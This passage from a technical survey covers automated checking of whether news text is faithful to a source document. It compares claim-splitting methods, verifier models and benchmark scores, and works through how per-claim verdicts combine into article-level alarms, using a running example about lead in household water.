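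To train the entailment model, Huang had a language model split 180 Wikipedia summaries repeatedly until nothing divided further. Huang then made examples of bad splits by leaving out some of the claims or taking claims from elsewhere in the results. The trained model labelled 99% of the held-out examples correctly, against 90 to 94% for four ready-made entailment models, but those examples came from the same process as the training data. On MultiNLI, a standard entailment test that draws on many kinds of writing, it scored 72%, while three of the four ready-made models scored 92% or more. Its accuracy on news could therefore be much lower than 99%.

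Huang then scored several splitters on Wikipedia-based texts. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, reached 96% completeness and 95% correctness. A much smaller model trained with the three measures as its reward reached 94% completeness and 99% correctness. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest entropy, 2.6 against about 0.3 for the other two, but only 24% completeness and 11% correctness. It produced many different claims, most of which didn't match the text.

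Tran and colleagues use simpler checks and include news in their tests. A grammar parser flags any claim that still joins two clauses with separate subjects, and the share of flagged claims is the atomicity violation rate. On 200 outputs the researchers labelled by hand, 94% of the parser's flags were right, and it caught about 90% of the violations. The entity preservation rate is the share of names, places, dates and numbers in the original that appear in at least one claim. The repetition rate is the share of claims that nearly duplicate another.

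They built their news benchmark from 1,000 headlines and descriptions in AG News, a collection of news items about world affairs, sport, business and science. Four models split each item:

| Model | Names, dates and numbers kept (news) | Same (Wikipedia) | Claims still joined (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 82% | 99% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 100% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 95% | 100% | 4% |
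| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 100% | 2% |

The models kept nearly every detail when they split Wikipedia sentences, but three of the four lost about a sixth of the details in news. Tran and colleagues think the dense wording of news items is the cause. When their program listed the missing details and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to try again, the model recovered almost all of them, and its score rose to 99.8%. Qwen3-8B improved only to 88%. Stronger models have appeared since, but the repair step is worth keeping because it adds little work and a number left out of the claims never gets checked.

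This measure also misses some errors. Their example "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" can be split into "The database crashed at 09:18 UTC" and "The website went offline." This split keeps every detail and joins no clauses, but it leaves the second claim without a time and omits that the crash caused the outage. The CREDENCE prompt tells the model to split "A because B" into A and B, whereas the prompt by Magomere and colleagues tells it to preserve causal links. News articles often get causes wrong, so preserving causal links suits them better. The entity measure would probably also miss both changes in the Harwick split that loses meaning, since "east of the river" isn't a name and "will" isn't a date or number.

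Another way to measure a split is to compare it with one written by people, as Zhang and colleagues did with their Chinese answers. GPT-3.5, given three examples, scored 11 out of 100 when its claims had to match the annotators' word for word, and 36 when close wording was enough. Llama3-8B scored 41 and 64 after training on 350 of the answers. The models are old, but the scores are also low because people can split a sentence well in different ways, and comparing against a single answer key counts the other good splits as wrong.

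### Quotations and attributed statements

News articles often report what people say. "The mayor said that nobody had fallen ill" contains two statements, one about what the mayor said and one about residents' health. The first can be true even if the mayor was mistaken. Magomere and colleagues tell the model to treat an attribution as a fact about speech, so the claim to check is "The mayor said that nobody had fallen ill". Liu and colleagues do the same by making the speaker the subject of the claim and the reported statement its object.

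When a model splits a statement into claims, it has to keep the speaker attached to each one, so "The mayor said A and B" becomes "The mayor said A" and "The mayor said B". If the model drops the speaker, the verifier can flag an accurate report or pass an invented one. Suppose an article accurately reports that campaigners said hundreds of homes had lead in their water, and the reference document includes both their statement and the city's count of 12. Without the campaigners, the claim becomes "Hundreds of homes have lead in their water", and the verifier raises a false alarm. Now suppose the reference document quotes the mayor saying pipe replacement could begin in May, and an article attributes this to an invented doctor. Without the doctor, the claim matches the mayor's remark, and the verifier misses the invention.

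Tran and colleagues found such losses in practice. The FActScore prompt turned a report that people "said they thought" something into a plain statement of what they believed. In another case, a claim about what a Facebook post said about 11 photographs lost much of its connection to the post. Their own prompt tells the model to keep the original reporting verb and never to turn a reported intention into an event. They also list 27 reporting verbs, including "said", "alleged", "admitted" and "revealed". An article can mislead by changing the verb alone, because "admitted" and "revealed" present a statement as true, while "alleged" leaves the question open.

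If a checker tests only whether the speaker made a statement, an article full of accurate quotations of false statements would have every claim marked as supported. Readers may remember the statements and forget who made them. A news checker could therefore split each attributed sentence into two claims, one that the speaker made the statement and the other the statement itself. The first would count towards faithfulness, and the verdict on the second would appear beside it. For example, if an article quotes a landlord who says that all the homes passed the test, the editor would learn that the quotation is genuine and that the notice contradicts it.

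Journalists also tend to name a speaker once and then report what that person said for several sentences. A splitter that receives only two sentences on either side of the one it is splitting may find no speaker for the later statements and present them as the article's own claims. Giving the model the whole article avoids this.

Magomere and colleagues allow the model to copy a direct quotation word for word as long as it stays linked to the speaker. A quotation is supposed to give the speaker's exact words, so a program can search the reference document for them, but only if the splitting step has not paraphrased them.

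## Judging a claim against the document

The earliest verifiers were entailment classifiers, small models trained on labelled pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. Other researchers asked the same questions of the text being checked and the reference document, then compared the answers. Since 2024 most verifiers have used either a small model trained only for this task or a prompted large language model. Most return only "supported" or "unsupported".

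### Balanced accuracy

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark usually used to test verifiers. It combines datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. The documents include news articles, interviews, meeting transcripts and web pages. Language models wrote most of the claims, and nobody planted errors in them, so the benchmark measures how well a verifier catches the models' own mistakes. It began with ten datasets, and the maintainers had added an eleventh by the time they published *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

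Plain accuracy would be misleading here. One of the datasets, AggreFact-CNN, has 558 summaries of news articles in its test portion, and annotators marked 501 of them as supported. A verifier that passed everything would be right 90% of the time without catching a single error. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims passed ÷ all supported claims + unsupported claims flagged ÷ all unsupported claims)

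The verifier that passes everything gets 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as a coin flip. The overall score on LLM-AggreFact is the plain average of the dataset scores, so a dataset of 358 claims counts as much as one of 16,371.

### Entailment classifiers

Kryściński and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary entailment data did little better than chance on summaries of full articles. SummaC (2022) addressed this by giving the classifier less text at a time, scoring each source sentence against each summary sentence. AlignScore (2023) instead used more training data, 4.7 million examples from several related tasks.

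Checking a claim against one sentence at a time fails when its support is spread over several. The corrected version of claim B from the water story is "The city asked 12 households east of the river to drink bottled water". One sentence of the notice says that the 12 homes are all east of the river, and another says that the city asked those households to drink bottled water. Neither supports the whole claim, so a classifier that takes them one at a time could flag a correct statement.

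The same weakness can hide errors. Tang and colleagues describe an interview in which a guest discusses airlines that blame weather and labour problems for disruption. The guest accepts the weather excuse but not the labour one. According to one summary, some airlines consider both beyond their control "but experts disagree". This is right about labour but wrong about weather, and a checker needs both the airlines' position and the guest's brief concession to notice the error.

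### Asking both texts the same questions

*Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) describes a second line of work that treats checking as question answering. A program writes questions about the claim, answers each one from the claim and again from the document, and compares the answers. For claim B, a question might be "Whom did the city ask to drink bottled water?" The article's answer is "households east of the river" and the notice's is "the 12 households with too much lead". The mismatch shows an editor what is wrong with the claim.

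The check depends on good questions. The answer to "When will pipe replacement begin?" is "May" in the article, and a program that extracts short answers may well take "May" from the notice too, although the mayor said only that work could begin then. The usual programs are also complicated. QAFactEval (2022) chains several models together. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, it cost more than twice as much to run as SummaC and scored slightly lower.

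In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) used a single prompt to have language models write the questions, answer them from both texts and compare the answers. This worked better than asking only for a verdict.

### MiniCheck

Tang and colleagues wanted a small model that would check every fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences where necessary. There were too few labeled real errors to train on, so they had language models write the examples.

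MiniCheck calculates a score M(D, c) between 0 and 1 for a document D and a claim c, and it counts the claim as supported if the score is above 0.5. With several documents, the highest score decides:

c is supported if max(M(D₁, c), M(D₂, c), …) > 0.5

So one supporting document is enough. This rule assumes that a single document contains all the evidence for a claim, and Tang and colleagues suggest joining the documents when it doesn't. The rule also ignores conflicts between documents. If the city had published an update on 8 March reporting two sick children, the claim that nobody had reported an illness would still pass, because the notice of 3 March supports it. A newsroom with several documents should therefore check claims against each one separately and look at the disagreements.

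The training set has about 14,000 artificial examples, built in two ways. One way starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences. If a separate check finds that the rest no longer supports the fact, the new document becomes an unsupported example.

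The two sentences supporting the fact that 12 Harwick homes exceeded the legal limit for lead might be "Samples from 12 homes contained more than 15 units of lead" and "The law allows 15 units." Without the second, the document still mentions lead in 12 homes, but a reader can't tell whether any law was broken.

The other way starts from documents that people wrote, so that the training text is more like the text the model will check in use. The program cuts a document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. The program then deletes one sentence at a time from each part and tests which facts in its summary the remaining sentences still support. It also compares each summary with the other two parts, which may give the same information in different words.

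Both methods produce pairs of documents that differ by one sentence, where one document supports a claim and the other doesn't. Both share the claim's topic, so a model can't use topic to tell which one supports it. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 existing entailment examples that earlier models had failed on, and trained several small models. The best has 770 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The table shows how it compared on the original ten datasets.

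| Verifier | How it works | Balanced accuracy | Cost of about 13,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| SummaC | Entailment between sentences | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | Entailment, broader training | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | Small model, artificial examples | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Large model with a prompt | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | Large model with a prompt | 75.3% | $107 |

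MiniCheck scored within a point of GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Much of its performance seems to come from its training examples. When the researchers trained AlignScore further on MiniCheck's 14,000 artificial examples alone, its score rose from 70.4% to 72.7%, even though it had already learned from 4.7 million others. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million ordinary examples, scored only 61%.

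The model gives a score without a reason, so an editor sees that a claim failed but not why. It was also trained only on English data.

Two other teams also got much worse results from MiniCheck. Eliav and colleagues measured 56% on long answers to questions, a type of text on which Tang and colleagues had reported 85%, though the two teams may have used different samples. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* left MiniCheck out of its results because the researchers' copy scored far below every other system, and they couldn't tell whether the model or their installation was at fault. Anyone who installs such a model should first run it on a few dozen claims with known answers.

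Several successors to MiniCheck keep its approach but change the training data. Across all 11 datasets, MiniCheck scores 75.0%, and FactCG (2025) scores 75.6% with about half as many parameters. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which the company Bespoke Labs trained on examples from a much larger Llama model, scores 77.4%.

Seo and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck lagged furthest behind large models on claims that require chaining several facts. They trained a model of similar size, ClearCheck, on 25,200 artificial examples of this kind. ClearCheck gained about 5 points of F1 (a score out of 100 that falls with misses and false alarms) on the multi-article *HoVer* claims and 7.5 points on a set that includes tables and other structured data.

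### Prompting a large model to reason

The simplest approach is to give a language model the document and the claim and ask for a verdict, as Tang and colleagues did with GPT-4. Better instructions raise accuracy. When Seo and colleagues put nine worked examples in the prompt, 11 of the 12 language models they tested improved. The F1 score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in their study.

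Eliav and colleagues prescribed the model's reasoning steps in a method called CLATTER. The model splits the claim into parts, searches the document for a passage that supports or contradicts each part, and labels the part as supported, contradicted or neither. It accepts the claim only if the document supports every part. They tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and four other models on three datasets. Compared with a plain request for a verdict, CLATTER raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the reasoning models and about 1.9 for the others.

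To find out which instruction mattered, the team added them one at a time on 100 examples from each dataset. Using three labels instead of two raised average accuracy almost one point above the plain prompt, and adding the search for evidence brought the gain to 2.3 points. In a manual check of 40 claims, two reasoning models working without guidance identified the right evidence for about 70% of the parts, counting cases where they correctly found none. With CLATTER they did so for 97 to 98%. Even when the verdict is wrong, the quoted passage makes the mistake easy for an editor to see. However, the output is much longer, so it costs more.

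Ye and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to guide the model. They borrowed a strategy that language teachers recommend for true-or-false reading tests, which is to look for explicit statements before inferring anything. After splitting the claim, the model goes through four criteria for each fact:

1. The document mentions the subject and the object of the fact.
2. The document explicitly supports the descriptions of both.
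3. The document explicitly supports the relation between them.
4. Anything still open can be inferred from the document.

Claim A is that tests found too much lead in 12 of 240 homes. The notice gives the number of homes explicitly but doesn't contain the phrase "too much", so that part of the claim stays undecided until the last criterion, where the model can infer it from "above the legal limit".

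With this prompt, the open model Qwen3-30B scored 76.3% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 74.7% when it judged whole claims without the strategy. A version of the model that reasons freely and at length scored 74.5% and used more than five times as much text, so a short plan helped more than longer reasoning on this task. In the mistakes the team examined, the model was often too strict, for example rejecting a fact over a slight difference in wording.

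The team then used the larger model's answers to train one with only 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Its score rose from 56.3% to 73.6%. Part of this gain depended on training with material similar to the test. When Ye and colleagues left out the examples based on LLM-AggreFact's development data, the model scored 62% after the first stage of training, instead of 71%. A small verifier trained on one kind of text may therefore do much worse on another, such as local news.

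### The leaderboard in November 2026

Decision models, a new type of program, now hold the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. A decision model takes a text and a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. TypeSafe created the category with its model Jev, according to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), and Perplexity, Cloudflare and others soon released open models with the same interface.

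*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the standings on 15 November 2026 and adds the authors' own system, which their company sells. The table puts these beside older verifiers and shows the two news datasets separately. AggreFact-CNN has multi-sentence summaries, and AggreFact-XSum has one-sentence summaries that paraphrase heavily.

| Verifier | All 11 datasets | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-XSum |
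|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 79.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 79.0% | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 78.7% | 65.5% | 77.9% |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 78.7% | 67.2% | 75.5% |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 78.5% | 63.9% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, test-taking prompt | 76.3% | 72.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 75.9% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
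| MiniCheck (2024) | 75.0% | 69.9% | 74.3% |

The order of the top five means little. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives Jev a score of 78.6%, plus or minus one point, and all five scores fall within that range. Overall scores have risen by about four points since MiniCheck, but none of the five decision models matches MiniCheck on AggreFact-CNN.

GauntletScore combines three models from different companies. Two inexpensive decision models check every claim. A large general-purpose model also checks it unless both are confident that the document supports the claim, and evidence against a claim counts only if two of the three agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the whole system scored 80.0% and the general-purpose model alone scored 79.6%, a difference too small to be meaningful. One strong model with a short instruction appears to be about as accurate, but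 the combination adds a record of the evidence behind each verdict.

Verifiers with similar scores can make quite different mistakes. One of the two decision models in GauntletScore, used alone, passed 89% of supported claims and caught 67% of unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. The full system passed 82% and caught 77%, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. If a newsroom checked 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, the decision model would catch 33 at these rates and raise 104 false alarms, while the full system would catch 39 and raise 172. With the full system, editors would read 68 more false alarms to find five or six more errors. Which is better depends on how much harm an error in print does and how soon editors start to ignore the warnings.

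*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* measured a similar trade-off and its price. Jev and GPT-6 Astra judged the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra's was 73.8%, but Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra. A thousand checks cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra, so an article with 40 claims would cost a fifth of a cent with Jev and about 36 cents with GPT-6 Astra. Even 36 cents is little compared with the cost of an hour of an editor's time, but it adds up for anyone who screens thousands of articles a day. The price of a check with a leading model has barely changed since 2024, when GPT-4 cost about $8 per thousand.

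A checker can also use both models, sending a claim to the expensive one only when the cheap one is unsure. On the 495 claims, this matched GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy for a third of the cost, but still passed 19% of the unsupported claims. Sending the same share of claims at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence did not help choose which claims to send.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, got better results on a different task, choosing between two answers. Accepting Jev's confident verdicts and sending the rest to GPT-6 was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict was clear from the text, but fell further behind when the judge had to work it out, as in mathematics or logic. Most news claims are of the first kind, but some need a calculation. If the water article had said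 that one home in 20 failed the test, the verifier would have to divide 12 by 240.

### Long documents

The weak results on AggreFact-CNN may be partly due to the length of its articles. Hobbs and Hinson sorted all 29,320 test claims by document length. Their two decision models scored about 80% on documents of fewer than 200 words and between 74% and 75% on documents of 800 words or more. The full system's score fell less, from 81% to 77%. The mix of datasets also changes with length, so length may not explain the whole drop.

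A simple method is to have the program reread the whole document for each claim. The prices per thousand checks, 5 cents for Jev and $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra, are for fairly short inputs of about 1,100 and 840 tokens (word fragments) respectively. Checking a claim against a document ten times as long would cost nearly ten times as much with GPT-6 Astra, unless the provider charges less for repeated text.

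The other option is to cut the document into pieces. This suits MiniCheck's rule, under which a claim can pass if any piece supports it, but a claim whose evidence is split between two pieces will fail. Entailment classifiers often have to cut or shorten long documents, and Ye and colleagues attribute some of the classifiers' errors to the lost information.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, reduce this loss by cutting the document at five scales. Their program, HallDetect, uses the whole text, then halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, which makes 31 pieces. An entailment classifier compares each claim with every piece, and the claim's score is:

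score = highest probability of support in any piece − highest probability of contradiction in any piece

A score near 1 means that some piece clearly supports the claim and none contradicts it. If the best support for claim D, about the two sick children, is 0.02 and the strongest contradiction is 0.90, the score is −0.88. For claim E, about last year's fine, both numbers would be tiny and the score close to 0. The score therefore separates "contradicted" from "not mentioned", a distinction most verifiers drop.

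Each of the five scales covers the entire document, so the classifier processes the text five times for every claim, and an article with 20 claims needs up to 620 comparisons. The classifier is small enough to do this on a home computer's graphics card, though Oukelmoun and colleagues did not measure the running time. Cutting the document also creates errors, because the classifier may wrongly report a contradiction when a pronoun lands in a different piece from the name it refers to.

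On a set of news summaries, HallDetect found 96 to 100% of the unfaithful ones, depending on which language model did the splitting, but only 58 to 64% of its flags were correct. Its F1 scores were 0.73 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. If half the summaries are unfaithful, a program that flags everything gets 0.67. When HallDetect's classifier was given the full article and summary at once, 83% of its flags were correct, but it found only 52% of the unfaithful summaries. HallDetect also splits the summary into claims, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement comes from cutting up the document. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck.

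### Wrong and disputed labels

A verifier can also lose points because the benchmark is wrong. Seo and colleagues judged about 16% of their 1,749 examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous. They had four language models judge every example and looked for cases where at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three further automated checks discarded disagreements with poor reasoning. The researchers read the remaining 344 examples themselves and found that the model had made the mistake in only 68.

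The labels on AggreFact-CNN's news summaries were especially unreliable. Annotators had marked 47 of the sampled summaries as unsupported, but after the review only 21 in the corrected set had that label. This affects how to read the leaderboard's AggreFact-CNN column. Only 57 summaries in its test portion are labelled unsupported, and GauntletScore's large lead comes mainly from flagging 33 of them, while one of its decision models flagged 21. If many of those 57 labels are wrong, some apparent misses are correct verdicts. Seo and colleagues caution that their 16% doesn't carry over to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples first.

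MiniCheck fell in the corrected ranking and lost its lead over o1. Its F1 score was 73.4 to o1's 72.7 before the review, and 81.2 to o1's 85.4 afterwards. On the ambiguous examples that the team removed, MiniCheck matched the original labels far more often than o1 did, scoring 30.9 to o1's 9.4. Part of its early lead therefore came from agreeing with labels that careful readers dispute.

However, the procedure may bias the result towards large models. The researchers reread only the labels that a large model had disagreed with, so wrong labels stayed in the benchmark when the models made the same mistake. They left those four models out of the ranking to limit this bias, but o1 is closely related to one of them, OpenAI's o3-mini.

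Better annotators alone would not solve the problem. *DeepFact* tested PhD-level specialists on claims from long research reports, with the correct labels hidden. Working unaided, the experts were right on 60.8% of the claims. In the next stage, a verifier that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence, and an expert decided whether to change the label. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy on the claims with hidden labels was 90.9%. A newsroom could maintain its own test set this way, rereading the document whenever the verifier and an editor disagree.

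## Combining the verdicts, and whether splitting helps

An editor who screens hundreds of articles a day needs one result per article as well as a verdict for each claim. Every extra claim gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake, so the rule that combines the verdicts affects how finely a checker should split the text.

### Aggregation rules

Most checkers use one of these rules:

- Any failure: the program flags the article if a single claim fails. A strict version fails every claim that is not supported, and a milder one fails only contradicted claims.
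- Share supported: the score is the share of claims that the document supports, as in FActScore.
- Weighted share: each claim has a weight for its importance, and the score is the weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight.

Claims A to E from the water story show how the rules differ. Suppose an editor gives a weight of 3 to A, B and D because readers may act on them, 2 to C, and 1 to E, which is about last year's fine. Only A passes on a strict reading of the notice, but B and C also pass on a lenient one.

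| Rule | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any claim is not supported | Flag | Flag |
| Flag if any claim is contradicted | Flag (B and D) | Flag (D) |
| Share supported | 1 of 5, or 20% | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Weighted share | 3 of 12, or 25% | 8 of 12, or 67% |

The reader's strictness changes the share by a factor of three but doesn't change the flag, because D fails either way. Weights make the most difference when few claims fail. The plain share would be 80% if either D or E were the only failure. The weighted share would be 75% if that failure were D, the invented sick children, and 92% if it were E, the unexplained fine.

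To weight claims, *MAD-Fact* (2025) collects several reference answers to the same question, splits them into claims, and gives more weight to claims that appear in more of the answers. A newsroom could do this with several reports of one event, but an invented claim such as D would have a count of zero because none of the reports contain it.

*VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, uses potential harm instead. Annotators rate how much harm each claim could do, and a statistical model adjusts for differences in how they use the scale. Potential harm suits news better, since a false claim can be harmful even if no other outlet prints it.

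Many verifiers return a score between 0 and 1 for each claim, and a program can combine the scores directly. The table shows four ways to do this for an article where one claim scores 0.1 and the rest score 0.9.

| Combined score | 5 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Geometric mean (multiply n scores, take the nth root) | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Harmonic mean (n divided by the sum of 1/score) | 0.35 | 0.64 |
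| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the harmonic mean flags the short article and passes the long one, although both contain one bad claim. Only the lowest score ignores length, but it can flag a whole article because of one verifier mistake. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) chose the harmonic mean in *Decomposition Dilemmas* to avoid that problem.

HallDetect, the program by Oukelmoun and colleagues, takes the geometric mean of its claim scores, which run from −1 to 1, but flags the whole text if any score is zero or less. That works well for claim D, which the notice clearly contradicts. Claim E scores close to zero, so a tiny difference between two small probabilities could decide whether the program flags the article.

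### How false alarms add up

Suppose an article has 20 claims, all faithful, and the verifier passes 95% of faithful claims. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Under the any-failure rule, the other 64% of faithful articles get a false alarm. A verifier that passes 99% of faithful claims still raises a false alarm on 18% of these articles. To bring that down to 5%, the verifier would have to pass 99.7% of faithful claims.

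Most flagged articles will then be faithful unless unfaithful ones are common. Take 1,000 articles, of which 50 contain one false claim each, and a verifier that catches 80% of false claims:

| | Passes 95% of faithful claims | Passes 99% of faithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful articles flagged (of 950) | 609 | 173 |
| Unfaithful articles flagged (of 50) | 46 | 42 |
| Flagged articles that are unfaithful | 7% | 19% |

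The verifier flags the false claim itself in only 40 of the 50 unfaithful articles. The other unfaithful articles that it flags are caught by chance, because it rejects a faithful claim.

Real verifiers can do worse than this. GauntletScore passed 82% of the supported claims in LLM-AggreFact, and at that rate 98% of faithful 20-claim articles would get at least one false alarm. The benchmark contains some wrong labels and many hard cases, so a verifier may do better on plain news claims.

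Errors are also not fully independent. A verifier that misreads one phrase in the notice will probably misjudge every claim that depends on it. Clustered errors fall on fewer articles, so the true figure is probably below 64%. If the claims in each article always passed or failed together, it would be 5%.

A more tolerant rule reduces false alarms but misses more unfaithful articles. If the program flags an article only when at least three of its 20 claims fail, the 95% verifier raises a false alarm on about 8% of faithful articles, but it flags only 21% of articles with one false claim. Scoring an article by its share of supported claims, with a cutoff just below 90%, is the same rule, so it is also poor at finding a genuine report with one altered detail.

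Rechecking failed claims with a second verifier works better, at least in theory. Suppose the second verifier has the same error rates as the first, and a claim counts as failed only if both reject it. The false alarm rate drops to 5% of faithful articles, the pair still flags about two-thirds of the unfaithful ones, and 41% of the flagged articles are unfaithful. Two language models often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

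HallDetect's results varied widely with the kind of text. On dialogue summaries, the version that used a Mistral model to split the text caught 94% of the unfaithful ones, but only 22% of its flags were correct, compared with 63% on news summaries. Oukelmoun and colleagues point out that the any-failure rule looks best on collections with many unfaithful texts, and most newsrooms would hope to have few.

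### Calibrated thresholds

A cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that sets the cutoff from examples with known answers, so that the error rate stays near a chosen level. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to answers that a language model had written from retrieved documents. Their method works like this:

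1. Split each answer into claims. Score each claim by how closely it resembles a retrieved document, multiplied by how closely that document resembles the question, and keep the highest result.
2. For each answer in a calibration set, find the lowest cutoff above which every remaining claim is supported. If a supported claim scores 0.9, an unsupported one 0.7 and another supported one 0.6, the cutoff must lie just above 0.7, and the good claim at 0.6 goes too.
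3. Rank these cutoffs and choose one high enough to cover the target share of answers, for example 95%.
4. Delete every claim below the chosen cutoff from new answers.

Rehman and Yeh used two language models and 60 questions from each of three question-answering sets. They calibrated on half of the questions and averaged the results over 100 different ways of dividing them. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers contained only supported claims. With filtering at the 95% target, 96% to 97% did.

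But the filter kept only 4 to 31% of the claims and left between 49% and 90% of the answers empty. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claim. With GPT-4o-mini on the Natural Questions set, 96% of answers met the standard, but only 10% still had any content, and 28% of those contained an unsupported claim.

The small calibration set probably made the filter harsher. Under the usual formula, the 95% cutoff from 30 examples is the highest of the 30 scores, so one bad answer can set the cutoff for all the others. The claim score measures resemblance, and a claim with one wrong number still closely resembles its source. A language model labelled the claims as supported or unsupported, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those labels are.

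A newsroom can calibrate an alarm in a similar way, though it can't delete sentences from somebody else's article. Suppose it has 200 articles that people have checked and found faithful. It runs the checker on each one, records the lowest claim score, and sets the cutoff so that 20 of the 200 scores fall below it. About 10% of future faithful articles should then raise a false alarm, however the verifier's errors cluster, because the calibration uses whole articles. Long articles need their own cutoff, since the lowest of 40 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of ten.

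The guarantee holds only while new articles resemble the 200 and the splitter and verifier stay the same. It covers only false alarms. To estimate how many errors the check misses, the newsroom needs a second set of articles with known errors.

### Short claims and strong verifiers

If every extra claim adds a chance of error, splitting has to make the verdicts better to be worthwhile. The case for it rests on four premises:

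- Short claims are easier to judge than long ones.
- The split preserves the meaning of the original.
- The verifier can match evidence to each part.
- The errors on the parts do not pile up.

Hu and colleagues tested splitting with several verifiers. They had GPT-4o-mini split 382 claims from Wikipedia and 184 ChatGPT answers, using the instructions from FActScore, VeriScore, or WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims. A search program then fetched evidence for each part. The table gives balanced accuracy.

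| Verifier | Text | Not split | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Wikipedia claims | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | Wikipedia claims | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Splitting helped the weak verifier a little on the Wikipedia claims and hurt the strong one a lot. The FActScore instructions, which produce the most parts, did worst in the three rows with stronger verifiers. AlignScore's two-point gain is weak evidence for splitting, since it leaves the verifier barely better than chance.

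This pattern may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Hu and colleagues write that Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from splitting with MiniCheck, while another team reported gains on the same dataset with a weaker entailment model.

Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model:

accuracy after splitting = accuracy on the parts × (1 − error added by splitting and searching)

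If a verifier is right on 80% of whole claims and 90% of the parts, splitting helps as long as it adds less than 11% error. If a better verifier is right on 93% of whole claims and 95% of the parts, splitting helps only if it adds less than about 2%. Supplying the reference document removes most of the search error, so splitting should do somewhat better in a news check than in these experiments.

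They also varied the length of the text by joining single-sentence claims from Microsoft Copilot's answers into 3,000 combinations of one to nine claims. GPT-4o then split each combination into a fixed number of parts. Without splitting, the F1 score fell from 94 for one sentence to 62 for nine. Some of this drop may come from the labels, since a longer combination is more likely to contain a false claim.

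Comparing texts of the same length avoids that problem. For five sentences, the score rose from 75 without splitting to 86 with three or four parts. For nine sentences, it rose from 62 to 73 with six parts, then fell back to 62 with nine. For a single sentence, the score fell with every added part, to 85 with nine. The best number of parts was never higher than the number of sentences, which suggests splitting a paragraph into roughly sentence-sized claims and no further.

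Even the preference for short claims depends on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) compared verifiers using the same search method. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was most confident on single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident on claims containing four facts.

Lu and colleagues then trained a small program to decide, step by step, whether to cut a claim in two, rewarding it for increases in the verifier's confidence. On claims from PerplexityAI's biographies, accuracy was on average 12 percentage points higher than with existing splitting instructions. On claims from ChatGPT's biographies, confidence rose but accuracy did not. For claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, accuracy was 65%, against 81 to 89% for the existing instructions. A verifier can be more confident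 about a short claim and still be wrong. The experiment compares only ways of splitting, so it doesn't show whether splitting is better than leaving the claim whole.

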